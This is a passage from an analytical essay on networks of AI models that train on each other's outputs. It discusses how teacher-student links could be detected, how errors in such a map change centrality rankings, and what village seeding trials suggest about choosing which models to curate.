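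A teacher model's provider can also find evidence in its own logs. Anthropic used network addresses, request details and information from other companies to connect accounts with each laboratory. It expresses high confidence in the result but gives no rate of false accusations. Logs record only what a customer asked for, so they can't confirm that the answers entered a training set.

Comparing two models' weights can reveal a hidden parent. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and often stays close to them, so a close match is strong evidence that the two are related. The match doesn't show which came first, but Laufer and colleagues cite a study by Sclocchi and colleagues in which models higher up a family tree tended to have larger weights. Comparing weights requires access to both models, and it can't identify a teacher whose student started from a different base model,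 because distillation copies behaviour without copying weights.

When both models are closed, outsiders have only the models' outputs as evidence. They can give a suspected student and several possible teachers the same prompts and look for the teacher whose answers are most similar to the student's. But Vu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found that models can grow alike without training on each other's outputs. A fair test would need comparison models that trained on similar human data but not on the suspected teacher's outputs.

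A teacher's developer could make the test easier by planting an unusual but harmless habit, such as answering in French, which Dubiński and colleagues passed on to students. If a student picked up the habit at the 17% rate they measured with finished text, twenty prompts that trigger it would have a 98% chance of producing at least one French answer. Finding the habit would be good evidence of a link, but not finding it would be weak evidence against one, since hidden traits often fail to pass between different base models.

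Any such test has to be very accurate before it can map a network. Suppose 100 of the 2,450 possible links among 50 models are real, and a test detects 90% of them but flags 5% of the pairs with no link. It would report about 90 real links and 118 false ones. For nine in ten reported links to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%. A developer investigating one suspected copy can accept a much higher rate than someone mapping the whole network. Both false and missing links on the map can direct oversight to the wrong model.

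### Who could act on the map

No organisation can order curation for every model in the network. Alibaba can curate Qwen before release, and Anthropic can curate Claude. A government or charity could pay for judgments, but it would still need a developer to train on them.

Each developer also has a reason to provide too little oversight. In the four-model network, anchoring T raises the total score by 2.46, but only 1 of that is T's own improvement, so if T's developer ignores the other models, it counts only 41% of the benefit. Anchoring B raises B's own score by 1 if nobody curates T, but by only 0.52 if someone does, so B's developer may prefer to wait for someone else to curate T.

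The incentives are even worse for distillation between rivals. The teacher's developer is best placed to influence the students, but it may be trying to stop them from learning at all. Anthropic is developing safeguards intended to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation. If these succeed, they will also weaken one way human judgments on Claude could improve other models.

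Fine-tuners can choose a well-curated root, check what survives their training and publish the result. Many of them are individuals. Hugging Face reports that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, so an agreement among a few large companies would leave out much of the network. Popular accounts that repackage models could add checks before many users download them, but they usually have no say in how the original developer trains the root.

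Hugging Face could ask developers to name a model's parents, teachers and datasets when they upload it. It can't retrain other people's models, but it could warn the owners of derivatives when someone finds a fault in the root model. Ma and colleagues call for a structured public database of such faults, like the one for software vulnerabilities. Without one, they had to search user discussions, and only 8.9% of the possible reports they collected described a real risk.

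## Choosing models from an incomplete or wrong map

A map with 90 real links and 118 false ones will rank some models in the wrong order. The harm depends on how much the models differ in their ability to spread a desired trait. If two models would spread it about equally well, choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. If the developer misses a model that is far better than the rest, much of the budget is wasted. It therefore helps to distinguish errors in the ranking from the losses they cause.

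*Stability of Influence Maximization* (2015) points out that nobody can directly observe how strongly one person influences another, so researchers have to infer it from noisy data. If small errors in those estimates led to much worse choices, influence maximization would have little practical value.

### Four measures of centrality

Many methods rank nodes by centrality, a score of how important a node is, computed from its position in the network. Four measures are common:

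- **Degree centrality** counts a node's links or adds up their weights. For a teacher, the useful version is the total share of training data it supplies to its students.
- **Betweenness centrality** measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. For each pair of other nodes, it takes the fraction of their shortest paths that pass through the node, then adds up the fractions.
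- **Eigenvector centrality** makes each node's score proportional to the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores, so a link to an important node counts for more. In a model network, the relevant neighbours are the model's students.
- **Katz centrality** gives every node a score of 1 to begin with and then adds the weighted scores of its neighbours.

With data shares as the weights, the Katz score of model j is:

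c_j = 1 + (sum over i of w_ij × c_i)

The standard version also discounts every link by the same factor. Here the shares do the discounting, because human text makes up the rest of each model's data. The table applies all four measures to the four-model network, with eigenvector scores scaled so that the highest is 1:

| Model | Data supplied (degree) | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Katz | Total score if anchored |
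|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 2.62 | 2.46 |
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.80 | 1.69 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Katz centrality matches the linear model. Its scores equal the gains per unit of curated share when that share is very small. For full anchoring, multiplying the scores of T and A by 0.94 removes the effect of the loop between them.

Eigenvector centrality fails here because D has no students, so it scores zero. B also scores zero because its only student is D, even though B supplies 80% of D's data. Betweenness gives T zero because no shortest path between two other models runs through T, but it ranks B first, and B is the best model to protect when nobody knows where a harmful trait will start. Degree happens to produce the same order as anchoring, and a developer can calculate it from each model's direct links alone.

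### How quickly rankings change

Researchers usually test a measure's stability by damaging a copy of a network they treat as complete, then comparing how the measure ranks the nodes in each version. Costenbader and Valente did this in 2003 with 11 centrality measures and random samples from 59 real directed networks. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, used random networks of different sizes and densities. They tested missing links, missing nodes, false links and false nodes separately. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as the error grew, and the measures responded in much the same way. Dense networks withstood most errors better than sparse ones, but sparse networks did better when links were missing.

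*Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) found that the measures differ much more on real networks. It tested 16 measures on 113 networks, removing or adding 1% to 30% of the links and making 1,000 damaged copies for each setting. It compared rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when every pair of nodes keeps its order and −1 when every pair reverses. With 30% of the links gone, degree still had an average correlation of at least 0.78 with the original ranking, which means roughly 89% of pairs kept their order. Most measures based on betweenness did worst, both in the full ranking and in the list of the top five nodes. Closeness, which scores a node by its average distance to the others, held up better, because losing a link often changes which path is shortest without changing the shortest distance much.

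*Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs* (Segarra and Ribeiro, 2014) proves that betweenness can jump after an arbitrarily small change in a link's weight, while degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality are stable under the paper's definition. Suppose two routes connect two groups of nodes, and one is very slightly shorter. The nodes on the shorter route get all the betweenness from connecting the groups, and a tiny correction to one weight can move all of it to the nodes on the other route.

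*Measurement error in network data* (Wang, 2012) argues that a measure's fragility depends on the details of its calculation, not on how much of the network it takes in. It also finds that measures tend to resist error less well in clustered networks where a few nodes have far more links than the rest. That is a bad sign for model networks, since a few parent models on Hugging Face have thousands of children each.

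Errors in the weights of known links seem to matter less than missing or false links. When Shvydun changed weights by up to 30%, the rankings from every measure tested still had an average correlation of at least 0.89 with the originals, though only five of the networks had weights. In the four-model network, if each link's share is up to 30% higher or lower than in the table, with human text making up the difference, T is still the best single model to anchor for every combination of errors. In the least favourable case, though, it beats B by only 2.02 to 2.00.

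Shvydun's results may not carry over to models. Most of the networks have fewer than 100 nodes, about the right size for a network of major models, but 44% of them record which film characters appear together. All the networks are undirected, so Shvydun couldn't test what happens when a link points the wrong way. The 16 measures also don't include Katz centrality. The most similar one is probably PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank was among the more stable measures in unweighted networks, but among the most sensitive to randomly added links in weighted ones.

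### A different choice with a similar result

Outcome losses are often much smaller than changes in the ranking would suggest. Erkol, Faqeeh and Radicchi (2018), in *Influence maximization in noisy networks*, chose 100 starting nodes in a network of 1,133 email users, using a greedy method on a damaged map. They then simulated an independent cascade on the true network. Each link transmitted with the same probability, which they set at half, equal to or twice the critical value, the point at which large outbreaks become possible. The table shows the average percentage of the network that the cascade reached:

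| Map used to choose | Half the critical value | Critical value | Twice the critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.4% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| Half the true links missing | 9.2% | 17.9% | 42.2% |
| One false link per two true links | 9.3% | 17.9% | 44.1% |
| One false link per true link | 9.3% | 16.1% | 43.7% |
| No links (random choice) | 6.5% | 14.0% | 42.7% |

At the critical value, adding one false link for every two true ones reduced the outbreak by only about 2%. But two selections from maps with different random errors shared on average only 31% of their nodes. Even with the correct map, repeated runs of the method agreed on only 56% of the nodes, because its scores come from random simulations. Erkol and colleagues conclude that a network can have many nearly optimal sets. So if the recommended models change after every revision of the map, a developer shouldn't assume that the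 earlier recommendations were bad.

The last column shows that when transmission was strong, a map with half its links missing did slightly worse than no map. Erkol and colleagues suggest that an incomplete map can lead the method to choose well-connected nodes that share links missing from the map and so reach the same people. With strong transmission, the best starting nodes also tend to have few links and lie further from the centre, and a random choice includes more of them.

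They also found that two errors can partly cancel. If the map shows only half the links but the developer believes each link is twice as strong as it is, the expected number of successful transmissions is still correct. Correcting only one error could make the choice worse.

Distillation probably resembles the left-hand column most closely, because in the linear model human text makes every influence fade as it travels. In that column, the map missing half its links kept more than nine tenths of the correct map's advantage over random choice. But this experiment spread the risk over 100 starting nodes. With only ten in the same network, the results were much noisier, and someone who can anchor only two or three models has even less protection from a single bad choice.

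### When the map leaves out whole models

A missing node is worse than a missing link in one respect, because nobody can treat a person, or curate a model, that they don't know about. In *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data*, Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020) measured how missing people affect outbreaks. They generated thousands of networks of 1,000 people, based on data about people at risk of HIV in Colorado Springs, and hid a random fraction of the people. They used the remaining map to choose whom to immunize, and simulated a disease on the full network ten million times for each setting.

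Without immunization, the average outbreak reached 58% of the population. Immunizing the best-connected 5% reduced this to about 43% with a complete map and 50% with four fifths of the people hidden. Immunizing the best-connected 15% reduced it to 11% with a complete map and 42% with four fifths hidden.

Much of the loss at 15% coverage can't come from errors in the ranking. With 800 of the 1,000 people hidden, the programme immunizes 150 of the remaining 200, so even a perfect ranking can exclude only 50 people. Another of Rosenblatt and colleagues' strategies also points to availability as a cause. In that strategy, visible people reported how many contacts they had, including hidden ones, which gave a correct count of each person's links. The strategy still became less effective as more people were hidden.

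The same distinction applies to the four-model network. If T is missing from the map and the developer mistakes T's data for human text, the developer will use the map to choose B, for a total of 1.80 instead of 2.46. But if T belongs to a company that would refuse to curate it, B was the best available choice anyway, and a better map would not have raised the total.

Choosing whom to immunize by degree or betweenness gave the best results until between 40% and 80% of the people were hidden, depending on coverage. Beyond that point, versions of the acquaintance method, which immunizes people whom others name, did better. So betweenness was still useful for choosing targets when fewer people were hidden, despite its unstable rankings. Random immunization was the worst strategy in every setting.

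In one version of the acquaintance method, every newly named contact joined the list of people the health workers could question. On the main set of networks, this version did slightly better when more people were hidden at the start, probably because naming tends to uncover the best-connected people first. Someone who asks developers to name their teacher models could likewise add any unknown models to the map and then question those models' developers.

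Targeting helped less in networks modelled on school friendships, which have few hubs. With 10% coverage and 40% of the people hidden, choosing by degree reduced the outbreak by 5 percentage points more than random immunization did, compared with 13 points in the Colorado Springs networks.

Rosenblatt and colleagues hid people at random, but closed models are more likely than open ones to be missing from a map because they are harder to trace. Some closed models are also widely copied teachers, and leaving one of them off the map could do more damage than leaving off many small derivatives. The threshold of 40% to 80% is therefore probably too optimistic for a model network.

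### Two errors in the four-model example

Suppose a developer relies on the original table of data shares, but D's owner has since changed its training mix. D now takes 50% of its data from A, 30% from B and 20% from people. The developer can anchor two models:

| Anchored pair | Total on the old map | True total |
|---|---|---|
| T and B | **3.40** | 3.20 |
| T and A | 3.08 | **3.28** |
| T and D | 3.08 | 3.08 |
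| A and B | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| A and D | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| B and D | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average | 2.82 | 2.82 |

Using the old map leads to choosing T and B, which is no longer the best pair but is only 0.08, or about 2%, worse than the best pair. The old map still provides 83% of the advantage that a correct map would have over choosing a pair at random.

Now suppose instead that the map has the link shares between T and A the wrong way round. In reality, T takes 60% of its data from A, and A takes only 10% from T, with human text filling the rest of each mix. B and D train as before. With one model to anchor, the results are:

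| Anchored model | Total on the old map | True total |
|---|---|---|
| T | **2.46** | 1.69 |
| B | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| A | 1.69 | **2.46** |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 1.74 | 1.74 |

The developer anchors T and gets 1.69 instead of 2.46, a loss of 31%. A random choice would have done slightly better on average. With two anchors, the same error reduces the total by 15%. Using the old map, the developer chooses T and B for a true total of 2.90, while A and B would give 3.40. The loss is smaller because B is a good choice on both maps.

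The two errors affect T's influence differently. When D switches to learning mostly from A, T still influences D because it is upstream of both of D's teachers. With T alone anchored, D's score even rises, from 0.38 to 0.44. Reversing the shares between T and A sharply reduces T's influence near its source. A's score falls from 0.60 to 0.10, B's from 0.48 to 0.33 and D's from 0.38 to 0.26. The most influential model is now A, which the map shows as T's student.

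Missing a link can do almost as much harm as getting a link's direction wrong, depending on which link is missing. For cases where the true network is unknown, Martin and Niemeyer (2019), in *Influence of measurement errors on networks*, propose judging a ranking by applying the suspected error to the observed map again and seeing how much the ranking changes. For the original four-model map, this means leaving out each of its five links in turn and counting the missing share as human text. T is still the recommended model in four cases. Without the link from T to A, however, the recommendation changes to B, which would give 1.80 instead of 2.46, a loss of 27%. So a wrong direction isn't always worse than a missing link, and the damage depends mainly on how much of the leading model's influence runs through that link.

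Neither 2% nor 31% is an estimate for a real network. With only five links, one mistake affects a fifth of the map, and there are few alternative routes or nearly equal choices to reduce the effect. A network of 50 models might have many of both, as the email network does. It might also depend so heavily on one closed teacher that a single wrong link would do more harm than it does here.

A map could realistically have teacher and student reversed, because a test that finds two models' outputs unusually similar doesn't show which one learned from the other. Release dates can often resolve this, since a model can't have learned from one that didn't exist yet, but they help less when both developers retrain regularly.

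### Choosing for the worst case

Instead of trusting a single map, a developer can look for models that would be a good choice on every plausible one. This is called robust influence maximization. In Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Influence Maximization*, each link has a range of possible transmission probabilities instead of one value. A chosen set of nodes S then has a robust ratio:

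g(S) = the minimum over all possible θ of σ_θ(S) / σ_θ(S*_θ)

Here θ is one possible combination of link probabilities, σ_θ(S) is the expected spread from S under θ, and S*_θ is the best set of the same size under θ. A robust ratio of 0.7 means S achieves at least 70% of the best possible expected spread, whatever the true probabilities are.

Their algorithm runs the greedy method twice, once with every link at the bottom of its range and once with every link at the top. It keeps whichever of the two sets spreads further with every link at the bottom. The proof of a minimum robust ratio relies on the fact that stronger links never reduce the spread. Wherever the true strengths fall within their ranges, the chosen set therefore spreads at least as far as it does with every link at the bottom, and no set spreads further than the best set does with every link at the top. Dividing the chosen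 set's spread at the bottom by the spread at the top of the set found there gives a number between 0 and 1. The minimum ratio is this number multiplied by 63%, the greedy method's own guarantee. If the number is 0.8, the minimum ratio is 51%.

The same argument works for the linear model when human text fills any gap in the shares. With one anchor and shares up to 30% too high or low, T's total is 1.89 at the bottom of the ranges and 3.17 at the top. Comparing all four models finds the best single anchor exactly, so the 63% factor isn't needed, and the guarantee for T is 1.89/3.17, or about 60%. But T is the best choice throughout these ranges, so the true robust ratio is 100%, and a low guarantee doesn't show that a choice is bad.

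Some networks have no good robust choice. Chen and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about the link probabilities, the best robust ratio can be as low as roughly k/n, where k is the number of chosen nodes and n is the size of the network. Even knowing that the probabilities lie within very narrow ranges doesn't always help. For example, a network might consist of two separate groups of equal size, each close to the point at which large outbreaks become possible. A tiny change in probability then decides whether a group has a large outbreak or almost none, so whichever group the developer chooses may turn out to be the wrong one.

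The linear model has no such tipping point as long as every model keeps some human data. Suppose each model that isn't anchored takes at least 20% of its data from people, and the map assigns at most a fraction δ of each model's data to the wrong sources. Each retraining then adds an error of at most δ to a model's predicted score and passes on at most 80% of the errors in its sources' scores, so no predicted score can be off by more than 5δ. If the map misplaces 2% of each model's data, no score is off by more than 0.10.

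### What extra anchors buy

He and Kempe (2016), in a separate paper also titled *Robust Influence Maximization*, start from a list of possible maps, one of which is correct. They prove that guaranteeing any useful fraction of the best robust ratio is NP-hard unless the method may choose at least about ln *m* times as many nodes as the solution it is compared with, where *m* is the number of maps. When the method may choose slightly more than that, their algorithm guarantees about 63% of the best robust ratio.

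This guarantee can require many more anchors. For a list of five maps and a margin of error of 0.1, the formula multiplies the number of anchors by 1 + ln 5 + ln 30, or about six, so a developer who wanted to match the best two anchors could need as many as twelve. Chen and colleagues object that the approach is useless when every link has its own range, because the number of possible maps becomes so large that the formula gives more anchors than the network has nodes.

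In practice, far fewer extra nodes were enough. He and Kempe tested Twitter networks that covered five topics and networks of news sites and blogs from six different months. With 50% more nodes, all three of their methods did at least as well as a solution chosen with knowledge of which network was the true one. With no extra nodes, the robust method was only slightly better than the other two. The networks probably had enough in common that influential nodes in one were usually influential in the others.

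Simple methods can still fail badly when the maps differ. In one of He and Kempe's constructed examples, one of two nodes activates 100 others, but the developer doesn't know which. The developer can choose two nodes, so choosing both of these guarantees a large spread. But choosing only one of them adds nothing in the worst case, so a method that adds one node at a time instead picks two safe nodes that activate one neighbour each. That method's robust ratio was 0.038, compared with 0.985 for the robust algorithm.

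Suppose a developer knows that T and A are linked but can't tell which of them learns more from the other. Anchoring T achieves 100% of the best possible total on one map and 69% on the other, and anchoring A does the reverse. Anchoring B achieves 73% on both, which makes it the robust choice. But B's total is only 0.11 higher than T's on the map where T does worse, and it is 0.66 lower on the map where T is best. If the two maps are equally likely, T and A each have an expected total of 2.08, compared with 1.80 for B. If one map is more likely, the model that is best on that map has an even higher expected total. B never has the highest expected total, so it makes sense only for someone who cares much more about the worst outcome than about the average.

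A second anchor removes most of the problem. Anchoring both T and A gives a total of 3.08 on either map. This is 25% more than the best single anchor achieves with a correct map, and 91% of the best total for two anchors.

The developer could also investigate the link before choosing. Chen and colleagues compared ways of collecting more data about uncertain links and found that testing the links reached by cascades from the currently chosen nodes worked better than testing every link equally often. In the four-model network, that would mean starting with the links around T. If both directions are equally likely, finding out whether T or A is the main teacher raises the expected total from one anchor by 19%, from 2.08 to 2.46. If the old and new versions of D's training mix are equally likely, finding out which is correct raises the expected total from two anchors by only about 1%, from 3.30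 to 3.34.

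## Village trials: what knowing the network was worth

The simulations of faulty maps assume a rule for how influence spreads, but trials in real villages don't have to. Researchers give information or a product to a few people, called seeds, and measure how many others take it up. By varying how they choose seeds across villages, they can estimate how much knowing the network helps.

One of the first studies to link seeds' network positions to outcomes followed a microfinance programme in Indian villages. According to *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson found in 2013 that participation was strongly correlated with the seeds' diffusion centrality, which counts the routes of up to T steps leading out from a person and discounts each step by the probability that information passes along it. The seeds' number of contacts correlated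 less strongly with participation. However, villages with central seeds may have had higher participation for other reasons.

### Hubs and friends of random people

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, ran a randomized trial with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. They mapped each village's social network by asking residents to name their spouses, siblings and friends. They then gave multivitamins or chlorine for purifying water to 5% of the people in a village. For each product, they assigned nine villages to each of three rules for choosing recipients: random people, the people named most often, or a random friend of each randomly chosen person.

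Each seed received four tickets to give to people in other households, who could redeem them for the same product at a local shop for a small fee. Anyone who redeemed one of these tickets received four more to pass on.

| How the researchers chose seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most often named | 61.0% | 55.9% |
| Friends of random people | 74.3% | 54.5% |

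For vitamins, choosing friends raised redemption by 12.2% relative to random choice (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 17.9%). Choosing the people named most often did worst, and it was the only rule that needed the full map. For chlorine, results did not differ significantly among the three rules.

The interval for vitamins is probably too narrow, because it assumes that tickets were independent, although the trial assigned whole villages to rules. With about 150 tickets per village, a correlation of just 0.03 between redemptions within a village would make the difference between friends and random people borderline significant. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between villages, the redemption rate at any given time for the first wave of tickets was still 1.65 times as high for friends, but the interval ran from 1.10 to 2.47.

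Kim and colleagues suggest that the hubs did badly because popular people tend to be friends with each other, so they reach the same part of the village. They suggest chlorine was different because villagers already used it to wash clothes and purifying water with it takes several steps, so people may have needed encouragement from more than one contact.

*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) tested friend nomination on a larger scale, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited households monthly for 22 months to teach them about maternal and child health. The trial varied the share of households visited, from none to all, and chose the households either at random or by friend nomination. No group used a full map to choose hubs. Two years after the start, the researchers compared 117 measures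 of knowledge, attitudes and practices across everyone in the villages.

They estimated what share of households each rule needed to match the results of visiting everyone. Friend nomination needed a smaller share on 34 of the 117 measures, by an average of 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 9.7). After adjusting for the visits that households actually received, it needed a smaller share on 93 measures, by an average of 2.9 points (2.2 to 3.6). Both averages cover only the measures on which nomination did better, so they overstate its typical advantage. For households that received no visits, the average advantage across 113 measures was 1.5 points (0.9 to 2.0).

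"Matching" means that the researchers couldn't detect a difference, and the test was weak because most groups had only 11 villages. As with vitamins and chlorine, nomination tended to help more when the intervention could easily change the outcome, although the correlation was only 0.20.

### Asking who spreads news

Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, compared three ways of choosing whom to tell first. In each of 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, they told three or five households about a free raffle for cash and mobile phones, which anyone could enter by calling a number. They chose the households at random in a third of the villages. In another third they chose respected elders, and in the rest they chose people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading information.

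Villages averaged 8.1 calls with random seeds, 6.9 with elders and 11.7 with nominees. Some random seeds were people villagers would have nominated. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that reaching at least one such person added 7.4 calls. Even with nominees, there was only about one call for every 17 households.

A second trial covered 521 villages in Haryana, where childhood vaccination rates were low. The researchers asked 17 random households in each village to name good spreaders of information, people they trusted, or people who were both. The six people with the most nominations then received regular reminders to tell others about monthly vaccination camps. In a fourth group of villages, six random households received the reminders instead.

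An average of 18.1 children received at least one vaccine at each camp when the seeds were random, compared with 23 when they were good spreaders. That is 27% more, though the paper's abstract gives the increase as 22%. Results for trusted people and trusted spreaders fell in between. They didn't differ significantly from the results for good spreaders or, for most vaccines, from those for random seeds, so the trial can't establish whether trust matters.

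Villagers can name good spreaders even though they are often wrong about who knows whom. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that this doesn't require knowing the links. If news travels with the name of the person it came from, someone who counts how often they hear each name will eventually rank everyone correctly by diffusion centrality. In 33 villages whose networks the researchers had already mapped, nominees tended to be central, even after allowing for leadership, location and number of contacts.

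But centrality didn't explain all of the nominees' success. Accounting for whether a village's seeds included a highly central person reduced the estimated benefit of including a nominee only slightly, though it made the estimate less precise. Villagers may also know who is persuasive or talkative, which a map of links wouldn't show.

### Farmers who need several sources

The trial in Malawi provides the best field evidence for using network data. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, studied how a new farming method spread in 200 villages. They compared seed farmers chosen using network theory with those chosen by a government farm adviser and those chosen by how close households were to each other, a cheap substitute for a network map. They conclude that targeting central farmers is important for starting the spread.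 Their results fit a model in which many farmers adopt only after learning from several people, so adoption can stall if the seed farmers are badly placed.

The total effect seems to have been small. Akbarpour and colleagues, discussing a 2015 draft of the study, report very little adoption beyond the seeds under any rule, though adoption was more likely when network data guided the choice of seeds.

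Hubs aren't always the better seeds when people need to hear from several sources before they adopt. *The Influence "Paradox"* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) argues that targeting hubs becomes less effective as more of a village's ties run through them, because the other villagers then have few ties to one another and can't reinforce each other's decisions to adopt. The paper supports this with simulations and a new analysis of the 32 Honduran villages. But the original trial couldn't randomly assign villages a network structure, and only nine villages per product used hubs as seeds.

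### A few more seeds

A programme could use more seeds instead of looking for better ones. Akbarpour and colleagues find that in an independent cascade, where each link passes on the news with probability c, it usually takes very few extra random seeds to match the best seeds that someone with a full map could choose.

Their simplest case is a large population of n people linked at random, with d neighbours each on average:

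1. Flip the coin for every link in advance, as Kempe and colleagues do. The successful links divide the population into clusters, and if a cluster contains a seed, everyone in it hears the news.
2. If cd is above 1, one giant cluster contains a constant fraction of the population, however large n becomes. The other clusters are tiny by comparison.
3. A planner who knew how every coin would land would put one seed in each of the largest clusters. Almost all the people reached would be in the giant one.
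4. A random seed lands in the giant cluster with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the population, so a handful of random seeds will almost certainly include one that does.

With cd at 1.5, for example, the giant cluster contains about 58% of the population. The chance that at least one random seed lands in it is 58% with one seed, 93% with three and 99% with five. In simulations with 1,000 people, seven random seeds reached at least 95% as many people as five seeds chosen with perfect foresight.

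If cd is 1 or less, there is no giant cluster, and even seeds chosen with perfect foresight reach only a tiny fraction of a large population. A map may still help, but word of mouth achieves little with or without one. The theorem also assumes that the number of seeds is small compared with n/log n.

Hubs don't necessarily change the conclusion. Suppose everyone in a village knows one central person and nobody else, and each conversation passes on the news half the time. Telling the central person reaches about half the village. Telling five random villagers instead does almost as well, because even though the central person is probably not among them, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them passes the news to that person.

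Akbarpour and colleagues tested this on real networks, using models of spread from the microfinance study and from a trial of weather insurance among Chinese rice farmers. They counted the random seeds needed to come within about 5% of the most central ones:

| Network | Central seeds | Expected number reached | Random seeds | Expected number reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfinance | 5 | 165 | 8 | 159 |
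| Microfinance | 10 | 175 | 11 | 169 |
| Weather insurance | 2 | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| Weather insurance | 5 | 20 | 6 | 19 |

By one estimate, surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000, or almost $1,600 per village, and take more than eight months. A network map that saves three seeds is worth buying only if each seed costs more than about $530.

### Where extra seeds fail

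The argument holds only if news has time to travel from random seeds to well-connected people. In the village with one central person, random seeds do badly if the spread stops after one step. In simulations on the Indian networks, it took 3 to 13 extra random seeds to match central seeds when the spread stopped after one or two steps, but always fewer than seven when it lasted four. The argument also fails when the goal is to block a harmful trait, because missing the central person can leave most of the village exposed.

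Random seeding fails most clearly when people need to hear from several others before they adopt. Suppose 200 farmers have an average of eight random contacts each, and a farmer adopts a method only after two contacts have done so. Two random seeds share about 0.3 contacts on average, so usually nobody else adopts. With four random seeds, only about two farmers are in contact with two of them. Two seeds chosen because they share many contacts could do much better.

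Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues reply that random seeding matches careful choice only when the spread has no time limit, one contact is enough and the number of seeds grows very large. They consider none of these conditions plausible in their villages. Their Karnataka trial partly supports them, because villages with five seeds didn't produce significantly more calls than those with three, while nominees produced 3.6 more calls than random seeds. But the reply is too strong as a general objection, because Akbarpour and colleagues' simulations also found small gaps between random and careful seeding with few seeds and limited time.

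Villages in the larger Honduran trial averaged 57 participating households, so an advantage of 7.4 percentage points equals about four extra households, and one of 1.5 points equals less than one. These rough figures are close to those in Akbarpour and colleagues' simulations, although they measure the value of friend nomination, not of a full map of the network. Four extra households might still be a lot of work, since each was due to receive 22 visits.

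The published version of *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) states its main result for the independent cascade. It concludes that either a few more random seeds can do better than the best seeds, or even the best seeds achieve only limited spread.

*Seeding with Costly Network Information* (Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2022) develops methods for choosing seeds after collecting only part of the network data. Its framework can be used to compare spending more on data with paying for more seeds, and one of the methods is practical for in-person surveys.

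### Would a few more curated models do as well?

None of these trials or theorems concerns distillation, so applying them to models is reasoning by analogy. In the four-model example, anchoring one extra model and choosing at random beats choosing the best smaller set. Two random models give an average total score of 2.82, compared with 2.46 for the best single model, and three random models average 3.53, compared with 3.40 for the best two. But this is because the network is so small that each anchored model's own score is a large part of the total. The extra anchor also means curating 100% more models in the first case and 50% more in the second.

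The result is very different in a larger network where one teacher supplies 60% of the training data for each of 49 students and people write the rest. Anchoring the teacher gives a total score of 30.4. Matching that score takes an average of 23 randomly chosen models, whereas five random seeds were almost enough in the village with one central person.

The difference comes from the direction of the links. Villagers can tell the news to the central person, who then passes it on at full strength, but a student normally can't change its teacher. Even if the teacher took 10% of its data equally from all 49 students, anchoring five students would raise the teacher's score to only about 0.01. Akbarpour and colleagues extend their theorem to directed links, but only when the links are random, there are no hubs, and a large group of people can all reach one another. Most models on Hugging Face belong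 to wide family trees with few loops, so a model network probably has no comparable group.

Extra seeds are also much more expensive. If anchoring each model costs $13,000, the 22 additional models in this example would cost $286,000. A developer could save that money by identifying the dominant teacher, without mapping the rest of the network. The teacher may cost more to anchor than a student, but it is still the better choice unless it costs about 30 times as much. In the earlier comparison of a million training examples with 52,000, the ratio was about 19.

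Retraining repeatedly to give influence more time to spread doesn't help random choice if there is no route from the students back to the teacher. It also requires more oversight, because keeping a model anchored takes new judgments whenever it retrains. Repeated exposure to one teacher isn't the same as exposure to several. In the linear model, a student that takes 60% of its data from an anchored teacher stays at 0.60, however often it retrains.

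The linear model has no threshold like the one that seems to affect Malawian farmers, but a pass mark for safety has a similar effect, as in the earlier example of a student with two teachers. With such a pass mark, scattering a few extra anchors at random would be an especially poor use of the budget.

Targeting hubs failed in the Honduran vitamin trial, but that is weaker evidence against targeting them in model networks. The popular villagers may have reached the same people, whereas anchored teachers overlap only if one is upstream of the other, and greedy selection already accounts for that overlap.

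Nomination, already suggested for finding models to protect, may be the most useful idea to borrow. Suppose a fifth of developers train on a particular teacher's outputs. If someone asks 17 randomly chosen developers which teachers they use, and all answer honestly, there is a 98% chance that at least one will name that teacher. Asking takes far less work than curating even one extra model.

Developers are unlikely to judge the whole network as well as villagers do, though. The proof about gossip depends on news carrying the name of its source, which synthetic text often lacks. Developers usually know which models taught their own, but they may not know which models taught those teachers.
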